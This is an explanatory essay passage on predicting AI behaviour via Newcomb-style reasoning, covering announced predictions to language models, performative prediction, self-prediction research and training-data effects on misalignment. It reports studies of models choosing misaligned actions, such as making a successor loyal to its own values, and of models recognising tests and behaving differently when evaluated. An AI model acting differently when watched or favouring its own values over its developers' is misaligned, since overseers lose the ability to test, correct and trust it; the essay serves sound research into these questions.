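Quantum physics rules out copying a person's exact state without disturbing it, and Neal expects that simulations of some people would often choose differently from the people themselves. An AI running on an ordinary computer is much easier to simulate, because the predictor can duplicate it exactly and run the duplicate on a faster machine in the same artificial surroundings. Developers who test language models similarly want the test to look like real use.

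If the simulation is imperfect, a predictor may run several copies and follow the majority. Neal calculates that with three copies, an opaque box and an agent that can randomise, the best policy is to take one box with probability 0.99983. If a single copy takes both boxes, the other two outvote it, while the original occasionally gains the extra thousand by taking both. On average this policy earns eight cents more than always taking one box, which shows that originals and copies needn't always act alike.

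### Turning the box into a market forecast

The full-box program gives the agent one input, the sight of a full box. A real agent may respond to much else before it chooses. The player in Arbital's stock-index example takes one box on seeing it full if and only if the S&P 500 rises that day, so the program needs a second input:

```
fill_box(agent):
    return agent("full", forecast_index()) == "one"
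```

The agent's code contains the rule "one box if the index rises", but not the closing price. To be right about this agent 99% of the time, the predictor must be right 99% of the time about whether the index will rise. The box then shows the predictor's forecast for the index, full for a rise and empty for a fall.

If the index rises on half of all days, the player finds the second box full about half the time and takes both boxes whenever it is empty, so the boxes bring in about $500,500 on average. Someone who always takes only the second box on seeing it full averages $990,010, so the forecast costs the player about $489,500. An even-odds bet that succeeds 99% of the time earns 98% of the stake on average. Betting $500,000 on the predicted direction therefore earns an average of $490,000, slightly more than the forecast costs, and betting $2,000,000 earns $1,960,000.

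This works only for someone who would in fact leave the $1,000. If the index has risen by the end of the day, the player has already profited from the bet and could gain another $1,000 by taking both boxes. A follower of CDT who is sure of being the original takes both boxes. Their copy does the same, so their box is empty whether or not the index will rise, and they learn nothing about the index.

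The player could tie the choice to any other event they will observe before choosing, such as tomorrow's weather or a coin toss. The predictor then has to foresee the event, know how the code responds to it, and present it convincingly to the copy. A copy that is following the market needs a whole day of believable prices, or it may realise that it is a copy.

Even complete knowledge of an agent's code does not help a predictor predict a truly random event. If the agent decides by tossing a fair coin, the predictor is right half the time on average, whichever conditional rule it follows.

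A predictor that can't forecast the market could instead treat the index as Nozick's predictor treats random choices. It would fill the box only for agents who, on seeing it full, would take one box whatever else they observed. The player who follows the index would then always find an empty box, so the box's contents would reveal nothing about the market. The predictor needs only the agent's code to apply this rule, but it has to work out what the code does for every possible input, which may take far longer than running one copy.

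## AI systems that are told what they will do

Language models are unusually convenient subjects for a predictor. A model's behaviour depends on its weights (the billions of numbers learned in training) and its prompt (the text it receives before it answers). Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model as often as they like.

A prediction can reach the model through the prompt or through the training data. A user might write "you are going to refuse this", or the training data might include thousands of articles forecasting that AI systems will deceive their developers. A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the model responds with a policy it already has, and a predictor can measure that policy before announcing the prediction. Training on a prediction can change the policy itself. The forecast then helps produce the model it describes, so forecasters can't test that model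 before they publish.

### Trying out an announcement

MacDermott and colleagues expect AI systems to face situations like Newcomb's problem fairly often. People rarely meet exact copies of themselves, they note, but other agents can duplicate or inspect an AI system's weights. Someone with the weights can find out how a model will respond to an announcement by putting it in the prompt and running the model. They can test every announcement they are considering before they make one.

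Most language models pick each word partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. A predictor who knows the random seed, the number that determines these picks, can in principle reproduce a single answer exactly. Without the seed, the predictor can run the model many times and estimate how often it gives each answer. If the model gives one answer in 700 of 1,000 runs, the estimate of 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points.

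Here is a hypothetical example with three models, each of which can do A or B.

| | Does A when told "you will do A" | Does A when told "you will do B" | How often "A" comes true | How often "B" comes true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70% | 40% | 70% | 60% |
| Model 2 | 10% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Model 3 | 90% | 10% | 90% | 90% |

With Model 1, an announcer who wants to be right should say "A". Either announcement is right more often than not, even though switching from "B" to "A" makes A 30 percentage points more common. Model 2 usually does the opposite of what is announced, so no announcement can be right more than 10% of the time, however much the model is tested. Model 3 does what is announced 90% of the time, whichever announcement is made, so the announcer can pick the behaviour it prefers.

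A test without any announcement can't distinguish these models. All three might do A 55% of the time when they aren't told a prediction. A tester who knew only that figure might announce "A" to each of them, and would be right 70%, 10% and 90% of the time.

The test prompt also has to match the real one closely. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports on models that sometimes identified as Hitler after fine-tuning (further training on a small, specialised set of examples). They did so in 31% of cases with no system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), 69% with the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!" and 0% with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", though neither instruction mentions Hitler. If one sentence can change the rate this much, a rate measured without telling the model the prediction is a poor guide to the rate when it is told.

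A model's behavior can sometimes be predicted without running it to the end of its answer. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) describes probes, which are small classifiers applied to a model's internal activity while it processes the prompt. They can often predict, before the model starts answering, whether it will refuse, give in to an attempt to bypass its safeguards or ignore the requested format. They do less well when the answer is long. A probe saves time, but the model still has to process a prompt that contains the announcement.

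### Announcing a percentage

Instead of saying "you will do A", the announcer could tell the model how likely it is to do A. Suppose Model 1's rate of doing A rises in a straight line from 40% when it hears "0%" to 70% when it hears "100%". If q is the announced probability, the actual probability is

f(q) = 0.4 + 0.3q.

The announcement is accurate when q = 0.4 + 0.3q, so q is 4/7, or about 57.1%. A tester who doesn't know the formula can find this value by repeatedly announcing the last rate measured. Announcing 40% produces a rate of 52%, announcing 52% produces 55.6%, and announcing 55.6% produces 56.7%, with later rates approaching 57.1%.

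Machine learning researchers call this performative prediction, meaning that a prediction can change what happens. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a navigation app that recommends the fastest route, which then fills with traffic because so many drivers take it. The survey describes developers repeatedly fitting a predictive model to data, releasing it, and finding that the release has changed the data. The tester's search for 57.1% follows the same process.

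An accurate percentage may not be the one that a forecaster has an incentive to announce. Suppose we penalise the forecaster by the squared difference between q and the outcome, counting A as 1 and B as 0. If a forecast has no effect on the outcome, this rule rewards honesty, because the average penalty is lowest when q is the true probability. With Model 1, the average penalty is

0.40 − 0.50q + 0.40q²,

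which is lowest at q = 0.625. The forecaster does best by announcing 62.5%, knowing that the model will then do A only 58.75% of the time. The exaggeration pays because it pushes the model away from an even split, which makes its behaviour easier to predict.

The incentive is much stronger with Model 3. If its rate rises in a straight line from 10% to 90%, announcing 50% is perfectly accurate but carries an average penalty of 0.25, while announcing 0% or 100% carries an average penalty of only 0.10. A forecaster judged by this rule would therefore always announce 0% or 100%, and could choose either because the penalties are equal.

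*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) notes that the best-scoring predictions in such cases usually differ from what the forecaster expects after making them, as with the forecaster who says 62.5% and expects 58.75%. The paper also notes that a prediction affects the outcome through people's reaction to it, so a forecast conditional on that reaction avoids this problem. Someone forecasting a language model's behavior can similarly give a separate rate for each prediction the model might be shown. "It does A 70% of the time when the prompt predicts A" stays true whichever prediction the model is then shown.

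### Experiments that come close

No one seems to have told language models what they were going to do, varied the prediction, and published how often it came true. So we don't know whether current language models are closer to Model 1, Model 2 or Model 3. The experiment would cost little to run, and given how much researchers have written about predicting these systems, it is surprising that no one seems to have published one.

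*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) provides the closest evidence. In three studies of moral reasoning with eight models, the models were substantially more likely to endorse a view if the prompt presented it as their own earlier judgment. This happened even when the earlier judgment was made up, and a single word could be enough to commit a model to a position it had never reached itself.

This looks like conformity, but a past judgment differs from a prediction because an agent often has good reason to stay consistent with what it has already said, and no such reason to match a stranger's forecast. The same research found that models moved towards other people's positions in proportion to how near those positions were, and did not move towards positions beyond a certain distance. If models treat announced percentages similarly, the straight lines in the examples above will be wrong for extreme announcements.

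A closer experiment with people is the fourth study in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), in which 201 participants played five rounds of a version of Newcomb's problem. After each round they learned what an AI had predicted and what they had won. The AI followed a fixed rule and never adjusted to the player, yet its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because the participants' choices drifted towards its predictions. Their estimates of its accuracy stayed at about 57.6% on average.

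Participants in this experiment could not see a prediction until they had chosen, so they could only guess it from earlier rounds. The result suggests that repeated exposure to predictions can make people more predictable. But a language model that starts each conversation afresh has no earlier rounds to influence it, so a tester would have to include them in the prompt.

### Asking the model to predict itself

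Someone without access to the weights could ask the model how it would respond to each announcement, but models are bad at predicting their own responses. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) points out that a language model can't run itself to see what it would output. The benchmark asks models whether they would refuse a question, how hard they would find it and what associations they would produce, and the models it tested performed poorly.

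*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' predictions about themselves with what they did in nine tests of behaviour, such as whether they give in when a user pushes back. The correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. But models' answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behaviour just as well, with a correlation of 0.28. Other models' descriptions of themselves also predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own description did.

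When a model is asked what it would do, its answer mostly reflects a general theory of how AI assistants behave, biased towards flattering answers. The most capable models showed no detectable improvement in knowledge specific to themselves. An announcer who asks a model "would you defy me if I said you would refuse?" will probably learn what assistants are supposed to do.

Fine-tuning can improve self-prediction, and models trained this way provide the best evidence of genuine self-knowledge. Llama 3 70B, fine-tuned to predict properties of its own answers, was 17 percentage points more accurate about itself than GPT-4o fine-tuned on the same facts about Llama. If the facts alone were enough, GPT-4o should have done as well. However, the fine-tuning slightly changed Llama's behaviour, so a fair comparison had to use the behaviour of the fine-tuned version. *Strangers to Themselves* also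 found that fine-tuning models on their own records changed their behaviour. The models learned to make some narrow predictions, but the improvement didn't extend far beyond the training tasks.

In one task from *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), a model reads an ethical dilemma and, without solving it, predicts the probabilities it would give the two options after reasoning step by step. This is closer to what an announcer needs. Adding an announced prediction to the dilemma would test whether the model can predict its own response to being told what it will do.

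Models also struggle to say what they would have done without some piece of information. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) studied this with facts that should not affect a decision, such as a job applicant's race or gender. Letting a model consult a copy of itself that hadn't seen the fact worked better than asking it to imagine not knowing the fact. A tester who wants to know how much an announcement changed a model's choice should likewise run a copy without the announcement.

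### Newcomb's problem put to language models

There is much more evidence about what models say when someone describes a predictor to them. The main dataset is DTBench, most of which the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote by hand. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, it has 407 questions with objectively correct answers and 130 that ask which choice the model favours. Guessing at random gets 40% of the first group right. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gets 98% right.

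Some of the questions involve visible predictions. One printed in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) is about Alice, who must decide whether to buy a sleep mask before playing transparent Newcomb. The mask is the blindfold that an agent following EDT would pay for if the predictor foresaw what the agent would do without seeing the boxes. Answering such questions correctly shows that a model understands what the theories recommend, but not what it would do with a full box in front of it.

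A high score on the questions about attitudes doesn't show whether a model would leave the thousand in transparent Newcomb either. The score is usually the share of answers that agree with EDT, which mostly agrees with FDT on these questions but disagrees with it in transparent Newcomb. When asked directly which theory is correct, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT in all 100 samples. This suggests they would leave the thousand if they acted on that answer.

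Some of the attitude questions also measure other things. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the documentation for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, discusses a question about whether an assistant must warn Alice after noticing that her machine-learning program will produce an agent that behaves more like a follower of CDT than of EDT. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which counts as the CDT answer. But someone who thinks EDT is correct might also answer "no" because Alice hadn't asked about decision theory.

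Models' answers can also depend on the stakes. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal check in early 2026, tested seven leading models on the ordinary, opaque problem, and all of them chose one box. It then reduced the million-dollar prize to $1,001. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxing is now worth $990.99 on average and two-boxing $1,010.01. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes. Grok made much the same calculation as DeepSeek but stayed with one box.

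The check used few samples and did not include transparent boxes. The writer suggested that the word "personal" in the prompt may have influenced the answers, and left Parfit's hitchhiker for later work. A fuller experiment would give the model a real choice between two amounts of some resource it can use in a task, show it the prediction, and repeat the trial many times with a full box and many times with an empty one. This would measure the model's policy without relying on its views about rationality.

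A model's stated views on decision theory can also change during training. After reinforcement learning (training by reward) in prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself, Kimi K2.6 was 3.4 times as likely to say that causal decision theory is the correct theory, though nobody had given it arguments for that view. The training rewarded each answer by how well it did compared with other answers to the same prompt, which favoured defection.

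### A learning agent that expects to be predicted

Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the environment responds to the agent's actions and not to its policy, but a predictor breaks this assumption. Suppose an agent plays the opaque version of Newcomb's problem repeatedly and learns the average value of each act from experience. While the agent mostly takes one box, the predictor mostly fills the opaque box, so the agent's occasional experiments with taking both pay slightly more. The agent starts taking both boxes more often, the predictor responds by leaving the opaque box empty, and the agent ends up with less money.

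*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a small agent built to handle such environments. The agent uses infra-Bayesianism, the worst-case framework from the discussion of Parfit's hitchhiker. It compares whole policies and lets the predicted outcome depend on the policy.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the visible box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The agent chooses a probability p of taking one box. A predictor with accuracy α reads the policy and predicts one-boxing with probability

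r = p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

The agent gets $10 whenever the predictor expected one-boxing and an extra $1 whenever it takes both boxes, so its average payoff is 10r + (1 − p). Raising p from 0 to 1 changes the payoff by 10(2α − 1) − 1, which is positive when α is above 0.55. The agent did take one box when the accuracy was above 0.55 and both boxes when it was below.

The result confirms that the program works, but the test was easy. The researchers gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the agent had nothing to learn, and it couldn't see the prediction. With transparent boxes, a policy would need one probability of one-boxing when the box is full and another when it is empty, and the experimenters would have to decide which probability the predictor responds to.

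The framework's caution helped more in another experiment, in which the better-paying of two options sometimes hid a trap. An ordinary Bayesian agent believed that 1% of worlds were dangerous. When 99% were actually dangerous, it had a catastrophe rate of 65%, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. When 99% were safe, the ordinary agent's belief was accurate and it typically lost 0.4 points, while the infra-Bayesian agent typically lost 39.6 by avoiding the better-paying option. Aryal and colleagues haven't tested how an infra-Bayesian agent would respond to an announcement whose source it can't assess.

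### Forecasts in the training data

A language model learns to continue text, and much of that text is about AI. Some researchers worry that if the text about AI mostly describes systems misbehaving, a model asked to act as an AI assistant will misbehave too. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means acting against the developers' intentions.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model was trained on ordinary text, mostly from the web, and another on ordinary text with most material about AI removed. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus millions of generated documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced difficult situations. In one model's documents the AI systems chose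 the misaligned action, and in the other's they chose the aligned one. The documents were written as research papers, news articles, science fiction and other kinds of text.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 situations with two possible actions. In one situation, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the model's own values. The generated documents covered 2,671 of these situations, and the researchers kept the other 1,503 out of the training data. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

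| Training text | Situations that the documents covered | Situations that they didn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding misaligned examples had a small effect on the situations they described and none on the others. The model seems to have learned some particular answers from them without becoming generally worse. The aligned examples had a much larger effect, which carried over to new situations.

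The model that read little about AI gives better evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment, because it chose the misaligned action much less often in both sets of situations. But the filter removed about 9% of its training text, including general discussion of AI as well as stories about evil machines, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from forecasts. The generated documents also contained more than forecasts. They explained why the AI had rejected the alternative, and a model may have learned from those reasons rather than from an expectation about how AI systems behave.

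All four models then received the same post-training, in which developers teach a model to hold conversations and refuse harmful requests. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the aligned examples. The model trained on misaligned examples also chose it less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. If so, training a model on pessimistic predictions about AI could make the finished model slightly safer.

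The documents still affected the models' choices when researchers added them only near the end of training. In tests before post-training, adding them late had a larger effect than spreading them throughout. After post-training, models trained on the aligned examples made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time if the examples had been present throughout and 15.2% if researchers had added them only in a last stage of a billion tokens. The models with aligned examples scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on general tests of ability.

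These models were far less capable than current commercial ones, and the researchers trained each version only once. Choosing between two written options is much simpler than carrying out a long task. Post-training did not include the reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks that leading developers now use. The aligned examples did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model becomes broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. So the study shows that text about AI can affect how a small model chooses, but not how large the effect is in a system like Claude or GPT.

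Fine-tuning experiments test more directly what happens when a model learns claims about itself. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) trained models to respond like a person with a particular belief about themselves. The training affected behaviour related to the belief but had little effect on compliance with harmful requests. Models trained to respond as though worthless were less likely to state a need of their own than those trained to respond as though worthy, by 12.5 to 15.3 percentage points in four of the five sets of models and 6.9 points in the fifth. Refusal rates for harmful requests were 94% to 100% throughout.

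*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) started with a version of GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on unpopular aesthetic preferences. The researchers fine-tuned the original GPT-4.1 on this model's descriptions of itself, and it became misaligned at slightly higher rates than the model that had written them. Fine-tuning on the original GPT-4.1's self-descriptions had no similar effect.

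The misalignment may come from what the model read about itself, or from subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from another model's writing even when the content has nothing to do with those traits. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have an unaffected model rewrite the descriptions in its own words. If the misalignment still appeared, the content would be the more likely cause.

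### Publishing a forecast of a model's behaviour

Anyone who publishes a forecast of a model's behavior should specify the model version and the contents of the prompt. "This model will do A" could be wrong if the model reads it. A safer claim is "in 1,000 runs of this version with this system prompt, the model did A 70% of the time when the prompt predicted A and 40% of the time when it predicted B". These conditional figures remain correct even if the forecast changes what the model does.

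Many models can search the web, so the published figures may end up in a prompt. A prompt containing both figures is different from either of the prompts in the test. This difference doesn't make the original figures wrong, but the forecaster needs to test the model with both figures in the prompt before claiming to know how it will respond to them.

The forecaster should therefore run the model with each possible announcement and with none. Varying who makes the announcement would also help, since a model may respond differently to its developer than to an anonymous user. Replacing the announcement with an unrelated sentence of the same length would show whether the prediction matters or whether any extra sentence would have the same effect.

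Forecasts about later versions are harder, because those versions may train on the forecast. Measuring the forecast's effect properly requires training one model with the forecast and another without it. Each of Tice and colleagues' main training runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, and a frontier model would need far more. Their result for documents added late in training suggests that the forecaster could run a test with less compute by giving an existing model a short extra stage of training.

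A single article is unlikely to have much effect. The misaligned examples in the study came to about 5.5 billion tokens, roughly four million times the length of a thousand-word article, and raised the rate of misaligned choices by at most six percentage points. Widely copied forecasts might matter more, and larger models might be more sensitive. Even so, the results support adding good examples to the training data more strongly than avoiding discussion of bad behaviour.

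All these measurements assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise when someone was testing it. Such a model resembles the agent that knows whether it is the predictor's copy. By behaving differently when tested, it can defeat even a predictor that has its weights and the exact wording of the announcement.

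Suppose a model that has been told "you will do A" does A 90% of the time when it recognises a test and 50% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 60% of tests, the tester will measure a rate of

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%.

In real use, where the model doesn't suspect a test, the announcement will be right only half the time. Running more tests won't correct the estimate, which will settle more firmly on 74%. Even a tester who knew that the model recognised 60% of tests could conclude only that the rate in real use was between 35% and 100%.

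Announced predictions may be especially prone to this problem, because ordinary users seldom tell a model what it is about to do, so the announcement itself could reveal the test. The tester could discard runs in which the model's written reasoning mentions a test, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. A better check is to make the same announcement to some users' models during real work, with the users' consent, and compare the results with those from the tests. If the model recognises only the tests, the two sets of results will differ, and the forecaster should publish the results from real work.
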